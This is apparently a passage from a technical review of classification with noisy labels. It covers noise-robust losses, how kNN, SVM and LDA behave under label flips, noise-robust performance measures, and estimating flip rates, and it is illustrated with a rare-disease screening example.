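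Most symmetric losses are not convex and are therefore hard to minimise. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, found a convex one, the "unhinged" loss. For a label y of +1 or −1 and a classifier score v, the hinge loss is 1 − yv but never less than zero. The unhinged loss is 1 − yv with no lower limit, so Long and Servedio's theorem does not apply to it. *An Average Classification Algorithm* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) proved that the symmetric condition is necessary as well as sufficient for this kind of robustness, and that the unhinged loss is essentially the only convex loss that meets it. With a limit on the size of the weights, minimising the unhinged loss gives a classifier that compares a new case with the average of the training cases, counting the recorded negatives with a minus sign. Symmetric noise multiplies this average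 by 1 − 2a and leaves its direction unchanged. An SVM with a very strong penalty on large weights gives the same classifier, so such a penalty also protects against noise.

A noise-tolerant method can still produce a poor classifier. In *The perils of being unhinged* (2021), Long and Servedio constructed another dataset of three places, which a straight line through the origin classifies perfectly. Minimising the unhinged loss on it gives an error rate of one half even when every label is right. The method is noise-tolerant on these data only because noise cannot make it worse. They add that the method has reached reasonable accuracy on natural data, so the example shows a limit of the guarantee more than it indicates how the method will perform.

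### Unequal flip rates

When a and b differ, the same substitution gives an expected loss of (1 − 2b)ℓ(+, v) + bC on true positives and (1 − 2a)ℓ(−, v) + aC on true negatives. The constants do not affect which predictions minimize the loss, but the two classes now have different weights. If a is 10% and b is 40%, positives have a weight of 0.2 and negatives a weight of 0.8. If 10% of people are ill, the true odds of illness are 1 to 9, but a learner that ignores the noise behaves as if they were 1 to 36, a prevalence of 2.7%.

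Such a learner can ignore the noise if the classes do not overlap, the model class contains a perfect classifier, and a and b are each below one half. The perfect classifier then minimises both terms at once, so the weights do not matter. If the best classifier is not perfect, van Rooyen and colleagues give a bound for the 0-1 loss, based on the work of Ghosh and colleagues. The error rate after noisy training is at most the best achievable error rate divided by 1 − 2r, where r is the highest flip rate of any case. This bound gives little protection for a rare class. With a prevalence of 1%, a best achievable error rate of 0.5% and a highest flip rate of 40%, the bound is 2.5%, but a classifier that declares everybody healthy has an error rate of only 1%.

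Knowledge of the noise can also help. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that no useful loss tolerates every pair of flip rates a and b with a + b below 1, but that knowing the ratio of a to b is enough to choose a suitable loss. Balanced error also avoids the problem, because it averages within each class instead of over all cases.

Neural networks learn slowly from symmetric losses and often underfit. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) therefore relaxed the symmetry condition in *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels*. "Asymmetric" here describes the loss, not the noise. They assume that each case is more likely to receive its true label than any particular wrong one. Suppose 60% of the labels for some kind of case are right and 40% are wrong. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, is lowest when the network gives the two labels probabilities of 60% and 40%, so the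 network reproduces the noise. An asymmetric loss is lowest when the network gives the more frequent label a probability of 100%.

Zhou and colleagues measure this property with an asymmetry ratio. It is 1 for the mean absolute error, a symmetric loss, and lower for losses that respond more to the less frequent label. A loss is asymmetric enough if its asymmetry ratio, multiplied by the ratio of right labels to the most frequent wrong ones, is at least 1. If 60% of the labels are right and 40% are wrong, the asymmetry ratio must be at least two-thirds. With cleaner labels a lower ratio is enough, so some convex losses that are easier to train with also qualify.

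Zhou and colleagues tested an asymmetric version of the unhinged loss on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With 60% symmetric noise, the new loss reached 78.9% accuracy, compared with 38.7% for cross-entropy. When wrong labels went mostly to one particular other class, the new loss was still ahead at a noise rate of 30%, by 84.9% to 79.3%, but at 40% it fell to 56.3% while cross-entropy reached 74.7%. They attribute the drop to underfitting after limited tuning, and combining the new loss with another one raised accuracy at 40% noise to 79.3%.

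The theory behind these losses assumes a network that can fit every true label, so it covers classes that do not overlap. When two classes overlap, a loss that always favours the more frequent label thresholds the noisy class probability at one half, so the corresponding threshold on the true class probability still shifts when a and b differ. If b is above one half, the assumption about true labels fails for the positive class, even where J is positive.

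### Three classifiers with unlimited data

Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, asked which standard methods remain consistent, meaning that their error rate approaches the lowest possible one as the data grow. They allowed a and b to vary from case to case. The best decision for the noisy label is then the same as the best decision for the true label if a + b is below 1 and

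(b − a) / [(2η − 1)J] < 1

The quantity 2η − 1 is close to zero for borderline cases, so the condition allows only a small difference between their flip rates, at least in the harmful direction. With a = 10% and b = 30% everywhere, the condition fails for people whose true probability of illness lies between one half and two-thirds. If nobody has a probability in that range, the noise is harmless even though it is asymmetric. If a = b for every case, the condition holds as long as the rate is below one half, even if the rate differs from case to case.

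A nearest-neighbour classifier classifies a new case by majority vote among the k most similar training cases. It can represent any boundary, and it remains consistent if the condition holds, every case exactly on the noisy boundary is a true toss-up, and k grows with the number of training cases but shrinks towards zero as a share of them. k must grow because a classifier with k = 1 copies a single noisy label. At a = b = 10%, it would flag about one in ten healthy people even if the two classes did not overlap. Cannings and colleagues point out that earlier reports of poor performance under noise came from small samples and small values of k.

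They also calculated that symmetric noise leaves the main part of the method's bias unchanged and multiplies the main part of its variance by 1/(1 − 2a)², which is 2.8 at a noise rate a of 20% and 25 at 40%. A larger k offsets some of the added variance. With five features and a suitably larger k, 20% noise makes the error in excess of the minimum about 1.6 times as large as with clean labels, and 40% noise makes it about 4.2 times as large.

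Cannings and colleagues showed that an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, which can draw boundaries of almost any shape, remains consistent if the features are bounded, the noise meets the same requirements as for nearest neighbours, and the penalty on complex boundaries shrinks slowly as the data grow. Under further conditions on how the classes and the flip rates behave near the boundary, the known guarantee on how fast its error falls is the same as for clean labels. This result is compatible with Manwani and Sastry's three-point example, in which the hinge loss failed, because that example used a different model class.

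Noise can even help when a doctor mislabels mainly the cases that look as if they belong to the other class. For example, among patients with a 60% chance of being ill (η = 60%), suppose the doctor labels 28% of the healthy ones positive and 12% of the ill ones negative. The probability of a positive label is then 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.28, or 64%. Positive is the best decision for these patients, so the noisy labels match it more often than the true labels, which are negative for healthy people who happen to look ill. If the flip rates follow the same pattern around the decision boundary, a nearest-neighbour classifier with five features has about a quarter less excess error than it would with clean labels.

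Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) fits a normal distribution to each class, with separate means and a shared variance, and puts the boundary where the two curves, weighted by class size, cross. Lachenbruch showed in 1966 that symmetric noise does not disturb LDA when the two classes are equally common. Cannings and colleagues show that at any other prevalence, the boundary keeps its direction but almost always moves to the wrong place, and more data do not correct this.

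The blood value with means of −1 and +1 shows how this happens. If 10% of people are ill and a = b = 20%, then 26% have a positive label. With clean labels, LDA starts from the midpoint between the class means, which is 0, and moves the cut towards the rarer class. The size of the shift is the variance divided by the distance between the means, times the logarithm of the odds against illness. This is 1/2 × log 9, or 1.10, so the cut is at 1.10, which is the best possible cut.

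Noisy labels change each of these quantities. Only 31% of the recorded positives are truly ill, so their mean is −0.38 instead of +1. The recorded negatives have a mean of −0.95. The midpoint falls to −0.67, the distance between the means shrinks from 2 to 0.56, and the variance within the recorded classes grows to 1.30. The odds become less extreme, at 74 to 26, which brings the cut closer to the midpoint, but dividing by 0.56 instead of 2 has a larger effect in the other direction. The cut lies 1.30/0.56 × log(74/26), or about 2.42, above the midpoint, at 1.76.

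| Limit with unlimited data | Clean labels | a = b = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 1.10 | 1.76 |
| Recall | 46% | 22% |
| False positives among healthy people | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Overall error rate | 7.0% | 8.0% |

Recall falls by half, while the overall error rate rises by only one percentage point. Because the noise is symmetric and the threshold is one half, the identity at the start of the section leaves the best cut at 1.10, and a nearest-neighbour classifier would find it. LDA puts the cut elsewhere because it fits a single normal distribution to the recorded positives, which are a mixture of ill and healthy people. For these values of prevalence and noise, the formula gives the best cut only if the class means are about 5.3 standard deviations apart, and at that distance the classes hardly overlap.

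Cannings and colleagues ran a similar example with two features, the same 10% prevalence and 30% symmetric noise. As the sample grew, the error rates of nearest neighbours and the SVM stayed fairly close to the lowest possible rate of 7.0%, but the gap between LDA's error rate and that minimum persisted.

Manwani and Sastry had listed Fisher's linear discriminant, a close relative of LDA, as tolerant to class-conditional noise. Both results are correct, because their version puts the cut at the overall mean of the data, which label flips don't change. In the blood example this mean is −0.8, so the cut stays there under any label noise and flags 42% of the healthy people.

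### When ignoring the noise is close to optimal

Under instance-dependent noise, some cases may be easy to learn from noisy labels and others impossible. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measure this case by case. For two classes, their relative signal strength is

(noisy η − 1/2) / (η − 1/2)

or zero if that is negative. It compares how clearly the noisy labels and the true labels favour one class. Symmetric noise gives every case the same value, 1 − 2a. With a = 10% and b = 30%, the value is 0.85 for someone whose true probability of illness is 10%, 0.35 at a probability of 90%, and zero at 60%, where most of the noisy labels are negative although most of the true ones are positive. Here the signal is weaker on the side of the positive class.

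Let ε be the share of cases whose signal strength is no higher than some level κ, and let n be the number of training cases. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues proved that every method that learns only from the noisy labels has, on some problem with these values, an excess error of at least ε/2 plus a term proportional to 1/(κ√n). More data shrink the second term but not the first. They also studied the simplest method, minimising the 0-1 loss on the noisy labels as if they were clean. If the model class contains the best classifier for the noisy labels, this method's excess error is at most ε plus a term that shrinks at nearly the same rate. So in the worst case, no method can do much better than ignoring the noise.

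How good that is in absolute terms depends on ε. If the true classes do not overlap, the best noisy decision agrees with the best true one for every case exactly when both flip rates are below one half everywhere. Guaranteeing agreement however the classes overlap requires the two flip rates to be equal for every case (a = b), though their common value may vary with the features. With more classes, ignoring the noise can work at higher noise rates. With ten classes and symmetric noise, nearly 90% of the labels can be wrong and the true label will still be the most frequent one.

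The theorem applies to minimising the 0-1 loss, but a large neural network trained from scratch on noisy labels tends to memorise them. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues therefore took features from a network trained on images without labels, and fitted only a linear classifier to the noisy labels. They tested this on hand-relabelled versions of CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). On the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels, 40% of which are wrong, accuracy was 95.7%, close to the 96.3% of the best specialised method. On CIFAR-100 it was 83.2%, against 73.8% for the best competitor, though much of that lead comes from the quality of the pretrained features. They estimate that the most probable noisy label is wrong for at most 4% of the images in the noisiest CIFAR-10 set, which would explain why ignoring the noise did little harm. All the classes in these datasets are the same size,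 so the experiment does not test the method on a rare class.

For a rare class, the guarantee can hold even when the classifier is useless. In the blood value example, suppose 10% of people are ill, a = 0 and b = 50%. The signal strength is then zero for everyone whose true probability of illness is above one half, which is 6.2% of the population. A learner that ignores the noise flags nobody, so its error rate rises from 7.0% to 10%, well within the bound, but its recall falls from 46% to zero. The lower bound applies to learners that know nothing about the noise except how strong the signal is. A learner that knew a and b would flag anyone whose probability of being labelled ill exceeds 25% and, given enough data, would restore recall to 46%.

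## Which performance measures can be trusted on noisy labels?

When labels are noisy and one class is rare, balanced error and AUC are safer targets than the overall error rate. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved that the best classifier by either measure is the same on noisy labels as on true ones, so one can look for it without knowing the flip rates.

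### Why balanced error and AUC survive the noise

Suppose a classifier misses a share M of the ill people and flags a share F of the healthy ones, so its balanced error is (M + F)/2. Now score it against the noisy labels. Among the recorded positives, a share 1 − c₊ are truly ill, and the classifier misses M of them. The rest are healthy. The classifier rightly leaves 1 − F of these unflagged, but the noisy labels count each one as a miss. The noisy miss rate is therefore

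(1 − c₊)M + c₊(1 − F)

and, by the same reasoning, the noisy false-alarm rate among the recorded negatives is

(1 − c₋)F + c₋(1 − M)

Adding the two and halving the sum gives

noisy balanced error = (1 − c₊ − c₋) × balanced error + (c₊ + c₋)/2

When J is positive, 1 − c₊ − c₋ is also positive, so of two classifiers, the one with the lower balanced error on the noisy labels also has the lower balanced error on the true labels.

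For AUC, draw one recorded positive and one recorded negative at random. With probability (1 − c₊)(1 − c₋), both labels are right, and the recorded positive scores higher with a probability equal to the true AUC. With probability c₊c₋, both labels are wrong, and that chance is 1 − AUC. In all other pairs, the two people belong to the same true class, so either is equally likely to score higher. The total has the same form as before:

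noisy AUC = (1 − c₊ − c₋) × AUC + (c₊ + c₋)/2

Random guessing scores one half on both measures, and noise moves every other score towards one half by the same proportion.

Menon and colleagues credit Blum and Mitchell with proving the balanced-error result for class-conditional noise in 1998. Menon's version covers the contamination model, so it also holds when researchers have chosen how many records of each label to keep.

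A classifier minimises balanced error by flagging everyone whose class probability exceeds the prevalence, π. Class-conditional noise moves this threshold to a + Jπ, which is the share of positive labels in the noisy data. The learner can therefore estimate the noisy class probability and use that share as the threshold. In the blood value example with π = 10%, a = 0 and b = 50%, the share is 5%. This threshold flags everyone with a value above 0, which includes 84% of the ill people and 16% of the healthy ones. The learner that kept a threshold of one half found none of the ill people.

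This rule needs a model flexible enough to represent the noisy class probability. Simpler models can be trained with the symmetric losses from the previous section, for which the losses under the two labels add up to a constant. The proof for balanced error relies only on this property of the 0-1 loss, and *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) extends it to other symmetric losses. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) applies symmetric losses to both balanced error and AUC.

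Both proofs assume that the classifier flags mislabelled people at the same rate as everyone else in their true class. Instance-dependent noise can badly violate this assumption. Suppose the 1,980 healthy people with a positive label in the screening records all had a suspected illness in their notes, and a classifier learns to flag such suspicions. If it flags all of these healthy people and 900 of the 1,000 ill people, its true balanced error is 6%. A classifier that flags the same 900 ill people and nobody else has a true balanced error of 5%. Measured on the noisy labels, the balanced error is 1.6% for the worse classifier and 36% for the better one.

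### How special balanced error is

Menon and colleagues also proved that, among weighted sums of M and F, only balanced error and its multiples have a value on noisy labels that is always a linear function of their value on clean labels. A related theorem is that, among measures with a unique best threshold on the class probability, balanced error is the only one whose matching threshold on noisy data can always be found from the recorded prevalence alone.

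Balanced error's immunity to label noise therefore comes with a fixed trade-off between missed patients and false alarms. At a prevalence of 1%, it counts one missed patient as heavily as 99 false alarms. A clinic that would accept only 20 false alarms per patient found needs a different threshold, and setting that threshold on scores learned from noisy labels requires some knowledge of the flip rates.

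These theorems are about measures that work under every possible contamination, but other measures can work when the noise has a known form. Accuracy works under symmetric noise because its threshold stays at one half. If the labels contain no false positives (a = 0), the recorded positives are a random sample of the ill people, so the measured recall is correct. The share of people flagged doesn't depend on the labels. Any measure built from these two numbers can then be trusted, such as recall squared divided by the share flagged, which Menon and colleagues trace to a 2003 paper by Lee and Liu.

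Precision falls outside both theorems, since it is not a weighted sum of the error rates and generally has no unique best threshold. The formula for the recorded prevalence applies within the group of people a classifier flags, so under class-conditional noise

noisy precision = a + J × precision

and the ranking of classifiers by precision survives. Precision alone is a poor target, because a classifier can maximise it by flagging one person who is almost certainly ill. But if a clinic can call back exactly 1,000 people, the classifier with the most recorded positives among its 1,000 also has the most ill people, apart from chance variation. With the number of flagged people fixed, that classifier is the best by recall and accuracy too.

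### The price when one class is rare

The factor that shrinks both measures depends strongly on prevalence. Substituting the formulas for contamination gives

1 − c₊ − c₋ = Jπ(1 − π) / [r(1 − r)]

where r is the recorded prevalence. The table shows its effect when a = b = 10%. The balanced error of 12.5% belongs to a classifier that misses 20% of the ill people and flags 5% of the healthy ones. The last column shows how many times as many noisy test records as clean ones it takes to estimate that balanced error equally well, when the flip rates are known.

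| Prevalence | 1 − c₊ − c₋ | Noisy value of a 12.5% balanced error | Noisy value of an AUC of 0.95 | Test records needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 20.0% | 0.86 | 2.3 times |
| 10% | 0.49 | 31.7% | 0.72 | 3.6 times |
| 1% | 0.08 | 46.9% | 0.54 | 9 times |

At a prevalence of 1%, an excellent classifier looks barely better than a coin toss on noisy labels, and a five-point difference in balanced error between two classifiers shrinks to 0.4 points. This wouldn't matter with unlimited data. But with 10,000 noisy test records, the corrected estimate of the 12.5% balanced error has a standard error of about 6 points, compared with 2 points for clean labels. The standard error increases less than the factor of 0.08 suggests because false positive labels make the recorded positive class about eleven times as large, and a rate measured on more records varies less.

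Training has a similar price. Menon and colleagues bound a classifier's regret, the amount by which its balanced error exceeds the lowest possible one. For class-conditional noise and a learner that minimises squared error, their bound simplifies to

regret ≤ e / [2Jπ(1 − π)]

where e is the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimated noisy class probabilities. Take a = b = 10% and an e of one percentage point. If half the population is ill, the balanced error is within 2.5 points of the best possible. At a prevalence of 1%, the bound is 63 points, which guarantees nothing.

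Most of that increase comes from the imbalance, since the bound would be about 50 points even with clean labels. But noise also makes e harder to reduce. For a group of people whose risk equals the prevalence, estimating that risk equally well takes 1.6 times as many noisy labels as clean ones at 50% prevalence, and 15 times as many at 1%. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) gives a bound for a related task, estimating the lowest balanced error any classifier could reach. That bound also grows as one class gets rarer, and is 50 times as large at 1% prevalence as at 50%.

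Menon and colleagues tested the theory on datasets from the public UCI repository. They set aside a fifth of each dataset as a test set with clean labels and randomly flipped labels in the rest, 100 times for each pair of flip rates. Each time, they trained a small neural network on the noisy labels and used the recorded prevalence as the threshold for its scores. The table gives the average balanced error on the clean test labels.

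| Dataset | Records | Prevalence | No noise | a = 20%, b = 10% | a = 40%, b = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits 3 and 8) | 13,966 | 49% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| Spambase | 4,601 | 39% | 6.9% | 7.7% | 10.5% |
| Segment | 2,310 | 14% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| Covtype | 38,501 | 7.1% | 11.0% | 11.9% | 13.6% |
| Housing | 506 | 6.9% | 10.9% | 40.4% | 47.9% |
| Thyroid | 7,200 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 7.5% | 15.8% |

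Balanced error's immunity to label noise helps only when the training data contain enough examples of the rare class. Covtype and Housing have nearly the same prevalence, but Covtype's training data contain about 2,200 true positives and Housing's fewer than 30. Balanced error rose by less than three points on Covtype, while on Housing the heavier noise left the network close to random guessing.

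On the thyroid data, balanced error depended far more on which class's labels were flipped than on the flip rate. Flipping 10% of the positives raised it only from 0.8% to 1.0%, but flipping 10% of the negatives raised it to 4.2%. The factor 1 − c₊ − c₋ is almost 1 when the positives are flipped and 0.19 when the negatives are. AUC degraded less than balanced error, falling from 99.8% to 97.0% under the heaviest noise in the table. The networks therefore still ranked patients well, and a badly placed classification threshold did more damage than worse ranking.

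### Testing on noisy labels

Researchers often have no clean test set, so the labels used to score a classifier contain the same errors as the training labels. In the earlier screening records, a = 2%, b = 10% and the prevalence is 1%. A strict classifier flags 900 of the 1,000 ill people and 99 of the 99,000 healthy ones. A lenient one flags 990 ill people and 297 healthy ones. F1, a popular summary of precision and recall, is twice the number of ill people flagged, divided by the sum of the total flagged and the total ill.

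| Measure | Strict, true | Strict, measured | Lenient, true | Lenient, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 90.1% | 81.3% | 76.9% | 69.7% |
| Recall | 90.0% | 28.2% | 99.0% | 31.1% |
| F1 | 90.0% | 41.9% | 86.6% | 43.0% |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 97.6% |
| Balanced error | 5.1% | 36.0% | 0.7% | 34.6% |

Measured recall falls sharply because 1,980 of the 2,880 recorded positives are healthy people, whom both classifiers correctly leave unflagged. Even a perfect classifier would have a measured F1 of 46%. Measured accuracy is barely above the 97.1% that a program would get by flagging nobody.

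F1 measured on the noisy labels also ranks the two classifiers in the opposite order from their true F1. The noise nearly triples the number of positives in F1's denominator, so the lenient classifier's extra false alarms lower the score less. A larger test set would make a researcher who relied on this score more likely to choose the worse classifier.

Known flip rates allow a correction. Menon and colleagues give formulas, based on earlier work by Scott and colleagues, that solve the equations for the noisy error rates. The true miss rate is

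M = [c₊ × noisy F + (1 − c₋) × noisy M − c₊] / (1 − c₊ − c₋)

For the strict classifier, the noisy miss rate is 71.8% and the noisy false-alarm rate is 0.19%. With c₊ = 68.75% and c₋ = 0.1%, the formula gives the true miss rate of 10%. Correcting precision requires only the Rogan–Gladen formula, applied to the people flagged, which gives (81.3% − 2%)/0.88 = 90.1%. These numbers and the corrected prevalence are enough to calculate the true F1 and accuracy.

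Corrected precision is more reliable than corrected recall when a is uncertain. If a is 2% but the researcher estimates it as 1.9%, the strict classifier's corrected recall is 81%. If the estimate is 2.1%, corrected recall is 101%, which is impossible. Corrected precision stays at about 90% in both cases. Corrected recall is as sensitive to a as the Rogan–Gladen estimate of prevalence, because its denominator is the estimated number of ill people.

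### When one error must stay below a limit

A screening programme may have to miss no more than 5% of ill people and, within that limit, raise as few false alarms as possible. Statisticians call this Neyman–Pearson classification. Yao, Rava and colleagues (2023) found in *Asymmetric Error Control Under Imperfect Supervision* that standard methods keep to the limit even when they ignore label noise, but they stay further below it than necessary and so raise many unnecessary false alarms.

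Healthy people mislabeled as positive raise the measured miss rate above the true one. To bring the measured rate below the limit, the method flags more people than it needs to.

In one example from Yao and colleagues, recast here in medical terms, a test score follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 in ill people and 2 in healthy people. The classifier flags everyone who scores below a cutoff. With clean labels, a cutoff of 1.64 misses 5% of ill people and flags 36% of healthy people. If 15% of the people labeled ill are healthy, the cutoff has to rise to 2.52 for the measured miss rate to be 5%. At that cutoff, the classifier actually misses 0.6% of ill people and flags 70% of healthy people.

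A rare class makes this much worse. In the screening records, 69% of the recorded positives are healthy, so a method that ignores the noise would have to flag at least 93% of all healthy people to get the measured miss rate down to 5%.

The standard method sets aside some recorded positives, sorts them by score, and chooses a cutoff that keeps the miss rate within the limit with high probability. For a 5% limit and 95% confidence, it needs at least 59 of them. Yao and colleagues keep this procedure but first subtract an estimate of how much the noise inflates the miss rate. In the notation used here, the inflation is

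c₊/(1 − c₊ − c₋) × (share of recorded positives flagged − share of recorded negatives flagged)

The two shares come from the noisy data, so only c₊ and c₋ have to come from elsewhere.

They tested the adjustment on the Spambase emails, with a limit of 10% on the share of legitimate emails marked as spam. The method was allowed to exceed this limit in 10% of runs. They flipped labels so that 5% of the emails in each recorded class were mislabeled, trained classifiers on 921 emails, and repeated this 1,000 times. Without the adjustment, the classifiers almost never exceeded the limit, but they let through 15% of the spam with random forests and 31% with linear discriminant analysis. With the adjustment, they let through 12% and 23%, and exceeded the limit in 8% to 10% of runs.

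The adjustment is safe only if the assumed contamination is not too high. When Yao and colleagues assumed 7% instead of the true 5%, the spam classifiers exceeded the limit in 22% to 24% of runs. In their simulations, overestimating contamination led to more violations as the data grew, from 14% of runs with 200 records per class to 46% with 2,000, because the allowance for chance shrinks with more data but the error in the assumption does not. Even unbiased estimates led to violations in about 20% of runs, since such estimates are often too high. The method therefore needs lower bounds on the contamination, which Yao and colleagues expect experts in the field to supply. Assuming 3% kept violations of the spam limit below 3% but let more spam through.

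Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, object that experts rarely have this information, and that with loose bounds the method can perform little better than one that ignores the noise. They instead estimate the noise from the noisy data. This requires an assumption about how the classes differ, because exactly the same data can arise when healthy people are mislabelled as ill and when some ill people have the features of healthy people. They assume that the log-odds of illness are a linear function of chosen features, as in logistic regression. In their simulations and tests on real data, the resulting classifiers performed nearly as well as ones built with knowledge of the truth.

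## How are flip rates estimated and used to correct training?

Zhang, Tian and Li had to make an assumption about how the two classes differ to estimate the noise from noisy labels. Every method that doesn't use re-checked labels needs such an assumption, because different flip rates can produce the same data. A learner with values for the flip rates a and b can use them to correct its loss, weights or predictions.

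### Why noisy labels do not determine a and b

Suppose the only feature in the screening records is a blood marker. The label is positive for 90% of the 1,000 people with the marker and 2% of the 99,000 people without it. At least three explanations fit these numbers exactly.

| a | b | Truly ill, with marker | Truly ill, without marker | True prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 100% | 0% | 1% |
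| 1% | 5% | 94.7% | 1.1% | 2% |
| 0% | 0% | 90% | 2% | 2.88% |

The first row describes a perfect marker with noisy labels, and the last describes an imperfect marker with perfect labels. More records of the same kind could not show which row is correct. The data show only that a is at most 2%, the lowest noisy class probability, and that b is at most 10%, which is one minus the highest. Even these limits are useful. Diochnos notes that learning algorithms often require an upper bound on the noise, and that under symmetric noise a learner can estimate one from the data.

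In 2013, Scott, Blanchard and Handy proposed a condition called mutual irreducibility that singles out one explanation. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2016) extended their analysis. The condition requires that the ill are not a mixture of some other group and a random sample of the healthy, and that the healthy are not a mixture of some other group and a random sample of the ill. This means the class probability η must come arbitrarily close to 0 for some cases and to 1 for others, though the classes may overlap everywhere else.

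If the two recorded classes differ, exactly one explanation with positive J meets this condition. It has the largest total contamination, c₊ + c₋, and makes the true classes as different as possible, so Blanchard and colleagues call it maximal denoising. It is the first row of the table.

If the condition is false, maximal denoising counts real ambiguity as label noise. This happens with the earlier blood value, with means of −1 and +1, if the standard deviation among ill people is 1.5 instead of 1. With 10% of people ill, nobody's probability of illness is below about 1.5%, because very low values are also fairly common among the ill. Even with perfect labels, the method would estimate that a is 1.5% and that only 8.7% of people are ill. With equal standard deviations, the condition holds and the error disappears.

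Blanchard and colleagues argue that the choice is nonetheless the natural one. They prove that it is the only possible choice for a rule that works for every pair of noisy classes, treats the classes alike, responds continuously to changes in contamination, and still recovers the same true classes after slight contamination. A researcher who knows more, for instance that both classes follow normal distributions, can reasonably choose differently.

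### Reading the rates off the extremes

Under this condition, estimating the rates looks easy. Noisy η is a + Jη, so it equals a where η is 0 and a + J, or 1 − b, where η is 1. Therefore

a = lowest noisy η

b = 1 − highest noisy η

Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, and Menon and colleagues independently proposed these range estimators. The learner fits a model to the noisy labels and gets the flip rates a and b from the model's lowest and highest predicted probabilities. People often call the cases at these extremes anchor points. Putting a and b into the Rogan–Gladen formula also gives the true prevalence.

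Each estimate depends on the model's prediction at one extreme. De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* that a poor prediction at a single point can ruin the result. Estimating a probability at one point also gets much harder as the number of features grows. With ten features and a moderately smooth η, halving the best guaranteed error takes about 4,000 times as much data.

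Menon and colleagues advise that the model must be flexible, because a linear logistic regression can predict probabilities close to 1 for extreme cases even if b is large. They also suggest taking the extreme predictions from cases that the model did not train on, which need no labels, and using the 1st and 99th percentiles because a single outlier can set the minimum or maximum.

Blanchard and colleagues tested another estimator, which uses the slope at the end of a classifier's ROC curve (its hit rate plotted against its false-alarm rate). This estimator uses counts of cases instead of single predictions and allows for their statistical uncertainty. In four tests with equal numbers of recorded positives and negatives, its estimates of contamination were off by at most 3.3 percentage points. The range estimator did much worse, but the paper's formulas for it swap c₊ and c₋, so the published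 estimates are probably swapped too. Swapping them back still leaves errors of up to 14 points.

### Why b is the harder rate when positives are rare

Real data may contain no case whose class is certain, and the resulting error in the estimated flip rates depends on prevalence. Suppose that an ill person is 100 times as likely as a healthy person to have the blood values most indicative of illness, and that the reverse holds at the other extreme. By Bayes' rule, the highest probability of illness at prevalence π is then π/[π + 0.01(1 − π)]. The table shows what the range estimators would give with unlimited data if the true values of a and b are 2% and 10%.

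| Prevalence | Estimate of a | Estimate of b |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9% | 10.9% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 17.3% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 53.8% |

At a prevalence of 1%, even people with the most suspicious blood value have only a 50% chance of being ill. The estimator treats them all as ill, so it overestimates b, the rate at which ill people are labelled healthy. Its estimate of a, the rate at which healthy people are labelled ill, is almost perfect because nearly everyone with a low value is healthy. But the error in b still makes the estimated prevalence twice the true one.

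Small samples also make b hard to estimate. At a prevalence of 1%, 100 of 10,000 people are ill, and perhaps 20 of them are clear cases. The share of these 20 with a positive label has a standard error of about 7 points when b is 10%. A learner that uses the highest of several such shares will tend to underestimate b, while one that smooths heavily will overestimate it.

Using a high percentile instead of the maximum can make the estimates worse. If 1% of people are ill and the classes don't overlap, the person at the 97th percentile of noisy η is healthy. Estimating b from that person gives 98% instead of 10%, and the estimated J is zero. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, used the 97th percentile in most of their experiments, but it performed very poorly on CIFAR-100, where the maximum worked better. They suspected the small number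 of images per class. A more likely cause is that each of the hundred classes makes up only 1% of the images, so the 97th percentile falls outside the class.

De Juan and colleagues avoid single points. For each class, their method selects a group of cases, of at least a chosen size, in which that label is as frequent as possible. It then counts the labels in the group. With two classes and 95% confidence, their bound on the error in a flip rate is

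(2/J) × (share of the group from the wrong class) + √(7.4/m)

where m is the number of cases in the group. The first term includes any failure to find the purest group. The second term shrinks at the same rate however many features there are.

Clear positives are still scarce. In a sample of 10,000 with 1% prevalence, a group of pure positives can have at most 100 members, and at that size the second term is 27 points. A group of 5,000 negatives reduces it to 4 points. Expanding the positive group beyond 100 would mean including healthy people, which increases the first term.

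*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) states that its author knows of no method for estimating flip rates from imbalanced data. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) tested VolMinNet, a neural-network method that estimates flip rates during training. Under symmetric noise, better estimates usually came with higher accuracy. But once more than half of the labels were wrong, the estimates got much worse and accuracy dropped, even on a balanced dataset.

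### Which labels to re-check

An expert who re-checks some labels can replace the assumption about certain cases. When positives are rare, choosing records at random wastes most of the effort. Among 750 random screening records, only seven or eight people are truly ill, so the estimate of b has a standard error of about 11 points. The standard error for a is 0.5 points, which is still too large for estimating a low prevalence.

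The same 750 checks can achieve far more. The expert could spend 250 of them on randomly chosen recorded positives, which measures c₊ with a standard error of about 3 points. Since

a = c₊ × recorded prevalence / (1 − π)

and the recorded prevalence is 2.88%, the standard error of a is only 0.09 points.

Checking recorded negatives at random is an inefficient way to estimate b, because only about one in a thousand of them is ill. It is better to score each person with a model that was not trained on that person's label, then re-check a random sample of high scorers, whatever their recorded label. Suppose the 2,800 highest scorers include 800 of the 1,000 ill people. A random 500 of them will include about 143 ill people, and the share of these ill people who were recorded as negative estimates b with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

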